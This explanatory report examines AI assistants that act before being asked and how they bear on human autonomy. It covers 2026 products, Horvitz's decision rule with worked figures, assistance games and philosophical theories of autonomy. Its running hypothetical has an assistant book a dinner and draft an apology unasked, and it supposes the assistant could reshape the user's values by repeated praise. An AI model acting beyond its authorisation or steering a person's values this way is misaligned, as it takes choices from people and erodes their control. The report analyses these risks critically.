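# Human autonomy and AI assistants that act before they are asked

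## What is anticipatory assistance, and why might it threaten autonomy?

Anticipatory assistance is help that a system offers or gives based on a prediction rather than a request. A simple example is a thermostat that learns a household's routine and warms the rooms before anyone wakes. Reactive assistance responds to a request, as when someone types a question and the system replies. Chatbots and voice assistants began as reactive systems. By the end of 2026, several large technology companies were offering assistants that read a person's mail and calendar, predict what the person will want, and then suggest it, prepare it or do it.

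Such help bears on autonomy, which means governing one's own life by one's own values and reasons. Philosophers disagree about what this requires, but most think it takes more than getting what one wants. A woman whose parents made every choice for her, and chose well, might be content and still not be running her own life. An assistant that correctly guesses what its user wants raises the same doubt about smaller choices, many times a day.

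Suppose Ana sings in a choir that rehearses on Thursdays, and a friend messages her to suggest dinner this Thursday. Ana's assistant reads the message before she does, predicts that she will accept, books a table and drafts an apology to the choir. By the time Ana picks up her phone, the table is booked and the apology needs only her approval. She may be delighted, but she may also have wanted to go to choir this week, or at least to decide for herself.

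Companies loosely call this sort of help "proactive". In *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, a proposal for a research workshop on human-computer interaction, Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) complain that people apply the label as readily to simple reminders and recommendations as to systems that anticipate someone's goals and act on them. A clearer test is whether the person asked for the help. If Ana sets an alarm for rehearsal, its ringing is reactive, even if it rings days later. If she tells the assistant to go through her mail every Monday and list what is urgent, the weekly lists are reactive too, because she requested them.

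Broad instructions are harder to classify. Suppose Ana once told the assistant to look after her invitations. She has then delegated, meaning she has knowingly given it the authority to decide or act within stated limits. But she has never considered this dinner, so the assistant can only handle it by predicting what she would want. Its help with the dinner is therefore anticipatory, even though it rests on something she asked for. Much of what companies now offer combines delegation and prediction in this way.

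### Five degrees of initiative

Initiative is how far a system goes unasked. Five degrees are enough to sort most of what assistants do.

| Degree | What Ana's assistant does | What it leaves to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | Nothing until she asks. If she asks whether she is free on Thursday, it answers that she has choir. | Everything, including noticing the message |
| Informs | Tells her that her friend has proposed dinner and that the date clashes with rehearsal. | The choice and all the arrangements |
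| Suggests one option | Adds that she could accept and miss one rehearsal. | The choice, with one answer already in front of her, and the arrangements |
| Prepares and asks | Finds a free table, drafts an acceptance and an apology, and holds all of it until she approves. | Approving, changing or refusing the plan |
| Acts and reports | Accepts, books the table, writes to the choir, and tells her afterwards. | Whether to undo it |

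A single episode can mix them. In the story as first told, the assistant acted on the table and only prepared the apology.

Some steps are larger than others. Up to "prepares and asks", nothing is sent in Ana's name if she does nothing, so her friend gets no answer and the choir still expects her. Once the assistant acts and reports, she ends up going to dinner unless she steps in. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) gives an example from the top of the scale. A chatbot helps with the wording of an email, but an agent (a system that carries out tasks as well as answering) could in theory receive a colleague's message, work out what the user might want to say, and send the reply by itself.

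An assistant's level of initiative can also change over time. Zargham and colleagues note that users typically want to keep control and prefer a low level of initiative at first, which can rise as they get to know the system. Researchers have also studied when an assistant should act, often by weighing the chance of a mistake against the harm it would do.

### What is on the market at the end of 2026

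Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for adults, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Meta (2026) advertises that Muse makes suggestions "unprompted" and acts on details a person mentioned only once, such as friends' dietary restrictions before a dinner party. Muse checks with the user before it sends an email or buys anything. It goes ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). When the reviewer in TechRadar's *I tried Meta’s new Muse AI agent* asked for help with email, Muse brought up an unopened message from the power company, offered to reply once the reviewer had picked a date, and left a draft for approval.

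OpenAI unveiled its own agents, dots, on 29 September. Its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises help "before you ask". A dot might notice that a television the user bought weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. The user approves every purchase, though OpenAI has made dots less likely to ask for permission they already have. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* reports that a dot with no task does background research, in which it can read but not send or change anything.

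Google offers Daily Brief, an opt-in morning digest that suggests next steps, and an agent called Tasks, originally named Spark. According to Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026), the agent is designed to ask before spending money or sending email. Tasks became free in 190 countries and territories in December, though not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, Britain or Nigeria, according to Infobae's *Google habilitó gratis en 190 países la función de Gemini* (2026). Many of the agent's advertised uses are chores that the user assigns it to do on a schedule or when a condition is met, which is closer to delegation than to anticipation.

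All three companies ask for approval at roughly the same point, before the assistant spends money or sends a message. Under such a rule, the assistant would check with Ana before sending her apology to the choir, but it might book the table without asking, since a reservation usually costs nothing. The rule is based on how much harm a mistake could do, not on whether Ana would want to make the decision herself.

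### The case for help without a request

Much of what an assistant could do unasked is tedious. In *Profoundly Proactive*, Siegler (2026), an investor and columnist who has been testing Muse and dots, says they mostly take on jobs he could do himself but puts off because they are dull, sometimes until it is too late. He argues that saving even five minutes on each adds up. This is one enthusiast's testimony, without measurements, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has a product to sell when he promises that agents will free up time for the things people enjoy. Still, putting off tedious jobs is a familiar experience. These jobs also bear on autonomy, because deliberation, the weighing of reasons and options before deciding what to do, takes attention. The attention Ana spends comparing restaurants is not available for deciding whether to go.

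This kind of help also catches what people forget. Siegler gets reminders to answer messages by deadlines that senders buried in the text. Suppose no assistant reads the friend's message and Ana does not open it until Friday. She misses the chance to choose between the choir and dinner, just as she would have if a machine had answered for her. Anyone who objects that assistants take decisions away from people should also consider how many decisions people already miss because their inboxes are full.

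Reactive help does least for people who find planning hard, whether from an attention disorder, early dementia, depression or exhaustion. To use it, they have to notice that something needs doing, remember that the assistant could help, and ask in time, which are the steps they struggle with. Siegler sees a milder version of this problem in everyone, since people who can ask for anything may feel overwhelmed and ask for nothing. A member of Ana's choir, for example, might love singing but keep missing rehearsals because he loses track of time. If an unrequested message at four o'clock gets him there, it has helped him live by his own values, so it would be odd to count it as a loss of autonomy.

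These benefits require different degrees of initiative, however. An assistant can help someone who forgets things just by reminding them. To save someone's attention, it has to prepare things for them, and sometimes act. Someone who struggles to get started may need the assistant to write a draft more than they need it to send one. So a person can accept the whole case for unrequested help and still object to an assistant that books something and tells them only afterwards.

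### Three worries about autonomy

Siegler recognises that an assistant can take too much initiative, but his concern is that people will turn it off because it pings them too often or makes creepy suggestions. A tactful assistant with good predictions would avoid both problems. It might also do well in the usual tests of whether people like a product. Zargham and colleagues point out that researchers have validated the common usability questionnaires only on reactive systems, and that evaluations often overlook users' sense of control and consent when a system acts unasked. Even an assistant that pleases nearly everyone could threaten autonomy in three ways: by displacing deliberation, steering people's choices, or weakening their capacity to choose.

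Displacement occurs when the assistant settles a question before the person can consider it. If Ana's assistant accepts the dinner and writes to the choir, she doesn't get to weigh her friend against her fellow singers first. She can cancel afterwards, but by then her friend is expecting her and the choir has made do without her, so cancelling is harder than declining would have been. Many displaced questions are no loss. Nobody wants to decide what to do with each piece of junk mail, and Ana may not care which of two restaurants she goes to. Displacement is a problem when she would have worked out what matters to her by answering the question herself, and an assistant has no sure way of telling which questions are like that. People disagree about whether she loses anything when the assistant correctly predicts her choice.

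An assistant can also steer Ana's answer when it asks her what to do. Choice architecture is the way options are presented, including their order, their wording, and the default, which takes effect if the person does nothing. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without removing options or changing incentives much. A finished acceptance letter with an "approve" button under it looks a lot like a nudge. Ana can still refuse, but she would have to write the refusal herself. The assistant could just as well have drafted the refusal, or both letters. Even an assistant that only informs Ana has to choose what to mention. "Your friend has asked you to dinner" and "Dinner would make this your third missed rehearsal" may both be true, but the first encourages her to accept and the second encourages her to decline.

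Steering becomes paternalistic when it is meant for the person's own good and she has not consented to it. For example, an assistant is paternalistic if it infers from Ana's messages that she is lonely and presses the dinner on her for that reason. An assistant that only tries to predict what Ana wants is not paternalistic, even when it predicts badly. Neither is one that favours restaurants that pay its maker, though few people would prefer such an assistant. Meta has pledged to keep Muse conversations out of its advertising systems, which partly addresses that concern.

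The capacity to choose might also weaken from lack of use, which would not be visible on any single Thursday. If the assistant deals with every clash between Ana's friends and her commitments for a year, she may get worse at noticing such clashes or at saying no. She may also become less sure how much the choir means to her, because she no longer has occasions to find out. It is also possible that none of this will happen. People stopped memorising telephone numbers without obvious harm to their judgement, and Ana could spend the time saved on small choices on larger ones. Deciding between these possibilities requires studies that follow people for months or years. The worry also applies to help that people request, since someone who asks a chatbot to resolve every clash in her diary could lose the habit of deciding in the same way.

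Guarding against displacement can make steering easier. The assistant could ask Ana about everything, but Meta's executives said at the launch of Muse that people who have to approve every small action may begin to approve by reflex, according to Axios. They were concerned about safety, but the same habit would leave Ana with little real say over her evenings. By the time the assistant asked her about Thursday, she would have tapped "approve" forty times that week, and she would tap it again after barely reading the draft.

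## How does an assistant decide when to act without being asked?

An assistant that can act unasked needs a way to choose between acting, asking and leaving the person alone. Much current research builds on a rule that Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, published in 1999. Under this rule, the assistant weighs how likely the person is to want something against how bad it would be to get it wrong. When Horvitz developed it, specialists were still arguing about whether software should take any initiative at all.

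### From direct control to mixed initiative

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated this question on stage twice in 1997, and their *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997) contains excerpts from the debates. Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which people point at what they want, see the result at once and can reverse it. One of his examples showed 1,500 films as dots on a screen, which the user filtered with sliders. He thought people will take responsibility for the results if they can see what a system is doing and predict what it will do next.

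Shneiderman illustrated the alternative with an accident at one of the debates. A colleague photographed the speakers with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, but it focused on the poster behind them, and almost every picture was useless. Shneiderman thought the blame might lie partly with himself for not explaining the camera, partly with the colleague for pressing the button, and partly with the manufacturer.

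Maes wanted software agents that learn a person's habits, take initiative and keep working while the person does something else. She argued that people had more information and tasks than they could manage, so they had to delegate. She said she would not repair her own car even if the engine had a perfect interface. She accepted that she would never learn about cars because she preferred to learn about other things. But she insisted that users who delegate tasks "must never feel out of control".

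By the end, Maes and Shneiderman were closer than the title suggests. Maes described agents as a complement to direct manipulation, because people would still want to look things up themselves. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", agreeing that software could adapt out of sight, as a car engine adjusts to the temperature, provided the driver could still predict what the pedals would do. That compromise covers much useful automation, but it doesn't cover Ana's dinner, because whether she goes to choir on Thursday is not a hidden technical detail.

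Horvitz looked for a way to combine the two approaches. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the system can start an action, and the person can easily call up, correct or dismiss the system. He had already worked on Lumière, a project that inferred what software users were trying to do from the program they had open, their recent actions and the words they typed when looking for help. Lumière contributed to Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paperclip that many users came to resent.

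His next system, LookOut, did a simple version of what Ana's assistant does. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes how LookOut read the email a person had just opened and estimated whether they would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the person, or opened the calendar with an appointment already filled in. If it couldn't identify a day, it showed the relevant week instead of guessing. Horvitz wanted it to behave like a courteous butler, so when nobody answered its question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

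The most LookOut did unasked, however, was fill in a form that the user could still edit or discard, which is "prepares and asks" on this report's scale of initiative. A wrong guess irritated the user for a moment. Systems that book tables and write to choirs can now use the same reasoning, but their mistakes are more serious.

### The rule, step by step

The system uses evidence, such as the words of a message, to infer the probability *p* that the person has a particular goal. In Ana's case, *p* is the probability that she would accept the dinner and want a table booked. The system can act or do nothing, and the person can have the goal or not, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the person.

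The expected utility of each option is the average of its two possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

- Acting: *p* × U(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × U(act, unwanted)
- Doing nothing: *p* × U(nothing, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × U(nothing, unwanted)

On a graph with *p* along the bottom, each of these is a straight line. The lines cross at a threshold, *p\**, where the two options are equally good. The system should act if *p* is above this threshold and do nothing if it is below.

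To find the threshold, set the two expressions equal and collect the terms. Two differences remain. The first is the cost of missed help, M = U(act, wanted) − U(nothing, wanted). The second is the cost of a false alarm, F = U(nothing, unwanted) − U(act, unwanted). At the threshold *p* × M equals (1 − *p*) × F, so:

*p\** = F / (F + M)

If unwanted help and missed help are equally bad, the system should act whenever the user is more likely than not to want help. If unwanted help is three times as bad, it should act only when the probability that the user wants help is above 0.75. Horvitz points out that unwanted help is worse for someone absorbed in another task, which raises the threshold, while missed help is worse for someone in a hurry, which lowers it.

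Asking first adds a third line to the graph. Being asked about something you don't want is usually less annoying than having it done for you, but if you do want it, being asked is a little worse than simply getting it. Asking therefore tends to do best when the system is unsure what you want. The single threshold becomes two, and the system does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts without asking above the upper one.

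LookOut came with default utilities, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Setting thresholds spares people from putting numbers on their annoyance, though any pair of thresholds still implies some view of how bad the mistakes are.

### Ana's dinner in numbers

The following figures are invented to show how the rule works. Suppose that booking a dinner Ana doesn't want causes her 6 units of trouble, because she has to cancel the table and explain herself to her friend and to the choir. Failing to help when she does want the dinner causes her 2 units, because she has to make the arrangements herself. Asking her causes 0.5 units, whether or not she wants to go, and the assistant then does as she says.

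The expected loss is 2*p* if the assistant does nothing and 6(1 − *p*) if it acts. The assistant picks the option with the smaller expected loss.

| Probability that Ana wants the dinner | Do nothing | Ask | Act | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 5.40 | Do nothing |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.00 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 1.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Act |

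Doing nothing has the lowest expected loss until 2*p* reaches 0.5, the expected loss from asking, at *p* = 0.25. Acting has the lowest expected loss once 6(1 − *p*) falls below 0.5, at about *p* = 0.92. Between those two values, the assistant should ask. If it couldn't ask, it should switch from doing nothing to acting at *p* = 0.75, where both have an expected loss of 1.5.

That figure of 1.5 is also the most annoyance a question can cause and still be worth asking. If Ana is so busy that a question would bother her more than that, the assistant should never ask. It should book the table if the probability that she wants the dinner is above 0.75, and do nothing if it is below. An assistant that follows this rule will consult people least when they are busiest, which may be when they would most regret an unwanted dinner.

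Making mistakes easier to undo also has a large effect. If the restaurant lets Ana cancel with one tap, and the assistant has not yet written to anyone, the harm from a wrong booking might be only 1. Acting is then better than asking once *p* exceeds 0.5. The approval rules of Muse, dots and Tasks roughly follow this logic.

### Adding a cost for taking the decision

Under the rule so far, acting can go wrong only if the assistant guesses wrong. If it guesses right, Ana gets the dinner she wanted and loses nothing. This leaves out displacement, but we can adjust the rule to include what Ana might lose even when the assistant guesses right.

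Let *v* be the cost to Ana of having the decision made for her, whether the assistant gets it right or wrong. The expected cost of acting becomes *v* + 6(1 − *p*), and the costs of doing nothing and of asking stay the same. If *v* is 0.25, the assistant has to be about 96% sure before it acts, and if *v* is 0.4, about 98%. Once *v* reaches 0.5, acting costs at least as much as asking, even if the assistant is certain of Ana's answer.

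Like the other numbers, *v* is an illustration, and nobody has measured it. Horvitz does not include such a term, though his equations allow it because the utility of a correct action can include anything the person cares about. But a designer who thinks of mistakes only as wrong guesses will set *v* to zero without noticing, and will then expect better predictions to justify asking less often.

The right value of *v* surely differs from one decision to the next. It is close to zero for sorting junk mail, and may be negative for someone who dreads choosing restaurants and would rather not do it. When the decision is whether Ana lets down her choir, *v* could easily exceed the half-unit penalty for asking a question. An assistant that used the same *v* for every decision would ask too many questions about restaurants or assume too much about the choir.

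The value of *v* matters less when the assistant cannot reach Ana. Suppose she is on a plane and her friend needs an answer before she lands. The assistant can then only act or do nothing. If *v* is 0.5, acting is better when *p* is above about 0.81. The assistant should rule out acting in her absence only when *v* reaches 2, which is as much as the help itself is worth.

Treating the decision as a drawback to be weighed therefore means that a large enough benefit can always outweigh it, which some people will reject. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of the field, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) handle permission differently. In their model, an assistant first rules out any action that the person has not authorised or that is too likely to do severe harm, and only then weighs the benefits and drawbacks of the rest. It keeps a record of what the person has agreed to. That record changes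 only when the person explicitly grants, changes or withdraws consent, so the assistant cannot infer permission from Ana usually saying yes. If she has never allowed it to answer her friends, it cannot accept the dinner however high *p* is, though it may still ask her.

That protects decisions Ana has thought to reserve. It doesn't help much with a broad instruction like "look after my invitations", which lets the assistant answer without specifying which answers she would rather give herself. When the assistant acts on an instruction like that, the size of *v* matters again.

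### Where the estimates come from

LookOut's designers trained it on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling, and it kept learning from what each user did. If the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored the message as another relevant example. It also learned when to offer help, and waited longer when the email was longer, because Horvitz found that people spend more time on long messages before they are ready for help.

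Present systems draw on much more information. Tang and colleagues list what an assistant would have to infer because it can't observe it directly: the person's goals, how urgently she needs help, whether she can be interrupted, and which long-term results she would endorse. The assistant can look for clues on the screen, in its memory of earlier conversations, and in whether the person accepted, refused or ignored its earlier offers or undid its actions. But memory can mislead if the person has since given up a goal. An assistant that remembers Ana's enthusiasm for her friend's company last spring may not know that the two have since quarrelled.

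Horvitz's basic equations compare acting now with not acting. In Tang and colleagues' model, staying silent also lets the assistant help later. For example, if Ana's friend writes on Monday about Thursday, the assistant loses little by waiting until Ana has read the message. Her reply may then settle the matter.

A recent system, *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), stays close to Horvitz's formula. It separates the probability that a person needs help from the probability that she would accept an offer of it. PRISM offers help only when the second probability reaches a threshold of F / (F + need × M), where "need" is the first probability. With Ana's values for F and M, the threshold is 0.75, as before, if she certainly needs help. If there is an even chance that she needs it, the threshold rises to about 0.86. When a case is close to the threshold, PRISM runs a slower round of reasoning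 that takes more computation before it decides.

Fu and colleagues tested PRISM on 233 recorded sequences of people coding, writing and going about daily life. The test set comes from *Proactive Agent* (2024), an earlier attempt to train language models to offer help unasked. More than half of the offers from GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, were false alarms. PRISM's share was 23%, or 26% when human experts judged the offers, and it still offered help nearly every time it was wanted. The comparison models are too old to show how often current assistants misjudge when to help, but the result suggests that a capable model can still be poor at recognizing when help isn't wanted.

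In the same experiments, however, a fixed threshold of 0.5 did better than one that moved with the estimated need when Fu and colleagues tested the thresholds without the rest of the system. The fixed threshold produced fewer false alarms and missed fewer chances to help. Fu and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration. In a calibrated system, about 70% of the predictions given a probability of 70% come true. Horvitz's rule assumes calibrated probabilities, so an assistant that estimates 0.95 when it should estimate 0.80 will book Ana's table when it should have asked her.

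An assistant can also go wrong by predicting the wrong thing. In Fu and colleagues' main tests, three AI models voted on whether the person needed help and would accept it. Their verdicts agreed with those of seven volunteers in 89% of a sample of 229 cases, but the volunteers were also judging on someone else's behalf. Even a perfect prediction of what Ana would accept may not match what she wants. Tang and colleagues warn that a high acceptance rate can come from persuasive defaults, or from offering help mainly to people who tend to say yes. An assistant that learns from choices it has influenced may end up confirming its own guesses.

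The assistant also learns nothing when it stays silent. If it offers to book a table and Ana refuses, it has evidence of a mistake, but it gets no such evidence if it says nothing when she would have been grateful for the offer. Tang and colleagues note that such a system will favour moments when offers are easy to accept and may overlook people it could have helped. The member of Ana's choir who loses track of time might never get a reminder, because he has never given the assistant a reason to think he would welcome one.

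### The missing measurements

Horvitz's rule also needs the costs F and M, and researchers have much less evidence for estimating these. In *When Should the Agent Speak?*, a 2026 survey of research on the timing of help, Tao An finds two bodies of work that rarely cite each other. Between 1999 and 2017, researchers carefully modelled the cost of interrupting people, but their systems could do little after interrupting. For example, *Proactivity in an Intentionally Helpful Personal Assistive Agent* (Myers and Yorke-Smith, 2007) offers only initial thoughts on how an assistant might anticipate and deal with problems. Since 2024, researchers have had capable systems, but they have mostly rediscovered the cost of interruption one part at a time. One group assigns a penalty to false alarms, another models mental load, and another counts computing time, but no study that An surveys combines them.

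Tests of timing have also been crude. According to *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), many of them mark one moment as the correct time to speak, often in a conversation that researchers made up. *FLUID* (2026) replaces the single moment with a window that opens at the first sign of need and closes when help would no longer be useful, and its human study checks those windows. This is a fairer test of whether help arrives in time, but it assumes someone has already decided which help was needed.

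The larger gap is in measuring benefit, which is harder for open-ended assistants than for health apps on phones. An app that encourages walking can decide at random whether to send a prompt at a given moment, then count the person's steps over the next half hour. If people walk more after a prompt than without one, the prompt did some good. Researchers accept such measures as a sign of success, so the app can use them to learn when to send a prompt. Nobody has an equivalent measure for Ana's Thursday. An assistant can easily count a booked table, but that doesn't show whether the evening fit the way she wanted her life to go.

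Researchers also have not followed people for long enough to find out. Tang and colleagues examined 13 test sets and studies of unrequested help, and none tracked individuals over the long term. In one that observed people using a system, 12 participants wore smart glasses for about an hour. Another ran for a semester with 1,508 students, but it did not link the records to individuals, so nobody could tell whether a particular student was better off by the end.

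This leaves designers to choose F and M themselves, or to train a system on acceptances, which leaves both implicit. An proposes a benchmark with an explicit penalty for interrupting and has tested its scoring on 131.5 hours of labelled material. The trial showed that the scoring can distinguish between policies. It could not establish the right penalty, and a benchmark of interruptions would not by itself provide any information about *v*.

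### Uncertainty as a safeguard

Research on assistance games, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley introduced in 2016, takes another approach. An assistance game has two players, a person and a machine, who share the same payoff. The payoff depends on what the person wants, which only the person knows. The machine starts with a range of guesses and narrows them by observing what she does and says. Because it is trying to satisfy preferences it doesn't fully know, it has an incentive to ask questions and to let her stop it.

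In Ana's case, the reason to ask first comes from the assistant's uncertainty about what she wants. Compared with doing nothing, booking a wanted dinner gains 2 and booking an unwanted one loses 6. At *p* = 0.9, acting without asking has an expected gain of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 6, or 1.2. If the assistant shows her the plan first and she vetoes it whenever she doesn't want it, the expected gain is 0.9 × 2, or 1.8. Her veto therefore adds 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 lost by asking her. If the assistant assumed she wanted the dinner, it would calculate the value of her veto as zero.

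This gives some protection against a machine that is confident but wrong about what someone wants. It also makes correction useful to the machine, because if Ana cancels the table, such an assistant learns something about her and has no reason to resist. Real assistants do not solve such games exactly, but the model explains why a system should treat its guesses about people as uncertain.

However, the protection shrinks as the assistant becomes more certain. At *p* = 0.95 the veto is worth only 0.3, so the assistant stops asking. The switch happens at about 0.92, the same threshold that Horvitz's rule gives, because both calculations value the question for the mistakes it prevents. If the assistant is uncertain only about which evening Ana would prefer, learning her tastes removes its reason to consult her. It would keep asking only if it also considered that she might want to decide for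 herself, which brings *v* back into the calculation.

An assistant's uncertainty also doesn't protect against considerations missing from its model. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2025), in *Knowing Isn't Understanding*, argue that a system can be well calibrated about everything in its model and still be badly wrong because the model leaves something out. Suppose the choir director told Ana in person that she would lose a solo if she was absent once more. Her assistant may be justifiably 95% sure that she wants the dinner, given what it knows about people who get such messages, but its estimate can't account for a conversation it has no record of. Asking Ana would reveal the solo, but the assistant calculates that it is sure enough not to ask.

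The argument for deferring to Ana also depends on her using her veto well. Suppose that, after a week of constant requests, she approves by reflex half of the plans she doesn't want. Her veto now prevents only half as many mistakes, so asking her is worth less. If the assistant notices this and the costs are the same as before, it should start acting without asking once *p* passes 0.83, instead of 0.92.

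## What makes a choice a person's own?

Whether Ana loses anything when an assistant takes a decision for her depends on what makes a decision hers. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (John Christman, 2003), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that an autonomous person's reasons and motives must not come from manipulation or other distorting forces. It sorts the usual requirements for autonomy into two groups, competence and authenticity. Competence covers abilities such as reasoning, self-control and seeing oneself without systematic self-deception. Authenticity concerns whether the desires and values a person acts on are her own. Ana is a competent adult, so the argument about her dinner is mostly about authenticity.

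Christman also separates basic autonomy from ideal autonomy. Basic autonomy is the status of someone who is responsible for herself and can speak for herself, and most adults have it under any sensible definition. Ideal autonomy is freedom from every distorting influence, and it may be beyond everyone. A person can also be autonomous in general but not in one respect, like a smoker who runs her own life but can't give up cigarettes. So Ana is still an autonomous person even though a machine booked her a table, but she may not be autonomous with respect to this dinner.

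Theories of autonomy fit Ana's case imperfectly because philosophers designed them to tell which of a person's own desires and actions are truly hers, and Ana's assistant booked the table. The assistant also accepted the invitation and wrote to the choir, then told Ana what it had done. The theories apply better to whether Ana's next action, skipping rehearsal on Thursday to go to dinner, is her own choice.

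### Wanting to be moved by a desire

Harry Frankfurt gave the most influential answer in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. He was writing about free will, but philosophers of autonomy soon adopted his ideas. He begins with first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as eat or sing. People also have desires about their desires, as when someone wishes she wanted to exercise. When a person wants a particular desire to move her to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. On his account, she has free will when she can be moved by the desires she wants to be moved by.

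Frankfurt compares two drug addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. One hates his addiction and fights it, so when he takes the drug he acts on a desire he would rather be without. The other doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt calls him a wanton, a category that also includes animals and very young children. The wanton addict may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants his craving to determine what he does.

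Ana may want both to see her friend and to sing. If she has resolved to be more reliable, she wants to act on her desire to sing. If she goes to dinner anyway, because her friend is expecting her and cancelling would be embarrassing, she is acting on a motive she would rather not have. In this she is like the addict who hates his addiction, though far less helpless. If instead she likes being someone who drops everything for a friend, going to dinner is her own choice, even if she didn't deliberate first. Frankfurt thought that some people have the will they want without effort, as when someone who wants to be kind is naturally moved by kindness. So on his account, skipping Ana's deliberation doesn't by itself make her less free.

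Ana can be pleased with the dinner and still not have gone freely. Another of Frankfurt's characters is a willing addict, who is happy to be addicted. As Scanlon explains, this man still lacks free will, because his craving would have moved him anyway, and it is only a coincidence that he wants to act on it. Similarly, Ana goes to dinner freely if she would have cancelled had she wanted to go to choir, but she lacks freedom in this respect if embarrassment would have taken her to the restaurant either way.

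Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, held that a person is autonomous only if she identifies with the influences that motivate her and came to identify with them in a way that meets certain conditions. But "identify" is ambiguous. If it just means admitting that one has a desire, addicts identify with their cravings. If it means approving of the desire, nobody is autonomous when acting on her faults, though people's faults are often as much their own as their virtues.

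Dworkin dropped the requirement partly because of such objections, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he asked only that a person be able to reflect critically on her desires and either accept them or try to change them. He also applied autonomy to a person's whole life more than to single acts, so on his view one booked dinner would hardly matter. An assistant would threaten Ana's autonomy if, over the years, it left her less able to ask whether she wants to live this way.

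### The regress and implanted endorsement

Accounts like these rest on endorsement, a person's approval of her desires on reflection, but it isn't obvious why that approval should have special authority. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, argued that a second-order volition is just one more desire, so it only adds to the desires already in conflict. If Ana's wish to be reliable needs a third-order desire to support it before it counts as her own, that desire will need a fourth-order one, and so on without end.

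Frankfurt anticipated this objection and replied that a person can end the regress by committing herself decisively to one of her desires. If a man wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, he has no further question to settle about whether he wants to want this. Watson thought the reply was arbitrary, because refusing to ask further doesn't explain why the desire is the man's own. Peeters writes in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later admitted his notion of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure". Frankfurt turned instead to satisfaction, which roughly means having no inclination to change one's inner state. Peeters thinks this stops the regress but doesn't explain what makes someone a person, which Frankfurt had hoped to explain.

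However, a person may be satisfied because someone has made her so. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson asks about the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people to love the lives they have. They might have the second-order volitions that Frankfurt requires. An assistant could do something similar on a small scale. If it spends a year congratulating Ana on her spontaneity whenever she skips a rehearsal, she may come to want to be spontaneous, and then approve of the dinner by a standard the assistant gave her.

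Frankfurt's defenders can accept this consequence. Nobody chooses the upbringing and experiences that formed her outlook, so an outside cause can't by itself stop the outlook from being hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) calls theories of this kind coherentist. On these theories, a person governs herself if her motives fit her present point of view, wherever it came from. The drawback is that an assistant skilful enough to change Ana's point of view would not count as overriding it.

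### Valuing and desiring

Watson proposed replacing higher-order desires with values. People can want things that they don't value. Watson gives the example of a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees nothing good in doing this and gives the desire no weight, rather than a little weight that other considerations outweigh.

Watson describes two systems in each person. The valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with the person's beliefs about the facts, lead her to judge what to do, all things considered. The motivational system is whatever actually moves her to act. She acts freely to the extent that the two agree. Her values are roughly the principles and aims that, when calm and not deceiving herself, she would say make up a good life.

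Watson thought that a person cannot step outside all her values at once. She can reject some of them only by appealing to others, and if she gave up every one she would have no standpoint from which to choose. He also thought that Frankfurt had misdescribed how people decide. Ana would normally ask whether dinner or choir was more worth doing, not which of her desires she wanted to win.

*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* argues that Watson has only moved the regress from desires to values. Ana's calm judgement that friendship outranks singing deserves authority over her impulses only if she has reason to trust her ability to make such judgements, and Watson gives no criteria for deciding whether she does. He could reply that nobody can check all their values from a neutral position, so a theory that required this would leave no one free. But that reply doesn't help with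 implanted values, and Watson concedes in a note that brainwashing and indoctrination are a problem for his account too.

On this account, going to the dinner is Ana's own choice if she thinks seeing her friend is the better use of Thursday, but not if she thinks she ought to be at choir and goes only because backing out would be awkward. An assistant will have trouble telling these cases apart. Watson admits that his distinction is hard to draw from behaviour, because people who value something usually also try to get it. The invitations Ana has accepted reflect awkwardness and habit as well as her values.

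Asking Ana doesn't always solve the problem. Watson notes that some desires affect a person's judgement, so that she thinks their object worthwhile only while she has them. If the assistant asks Ana the moment her friend's message arrives, she may sincerely answer that dinner matters more, but no longer think so an hour later.

### How the desire came about

Alfred Mele tells a story in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) about two equally gifted philosophers. Ann has worked very hard for years because she came to value hard work. Beth cares about other things as well and publishes less. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who give Beth Ann's values overnight. The next morning Beth wants to work all day, and on reflection she wholeheartedly approves of this desire. Neither Frankfurt nor Watson could find a relevant difference between the two women's present states of mind. Mele concludes that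 Beth's devotion to work isn't her own, because of how she got it.

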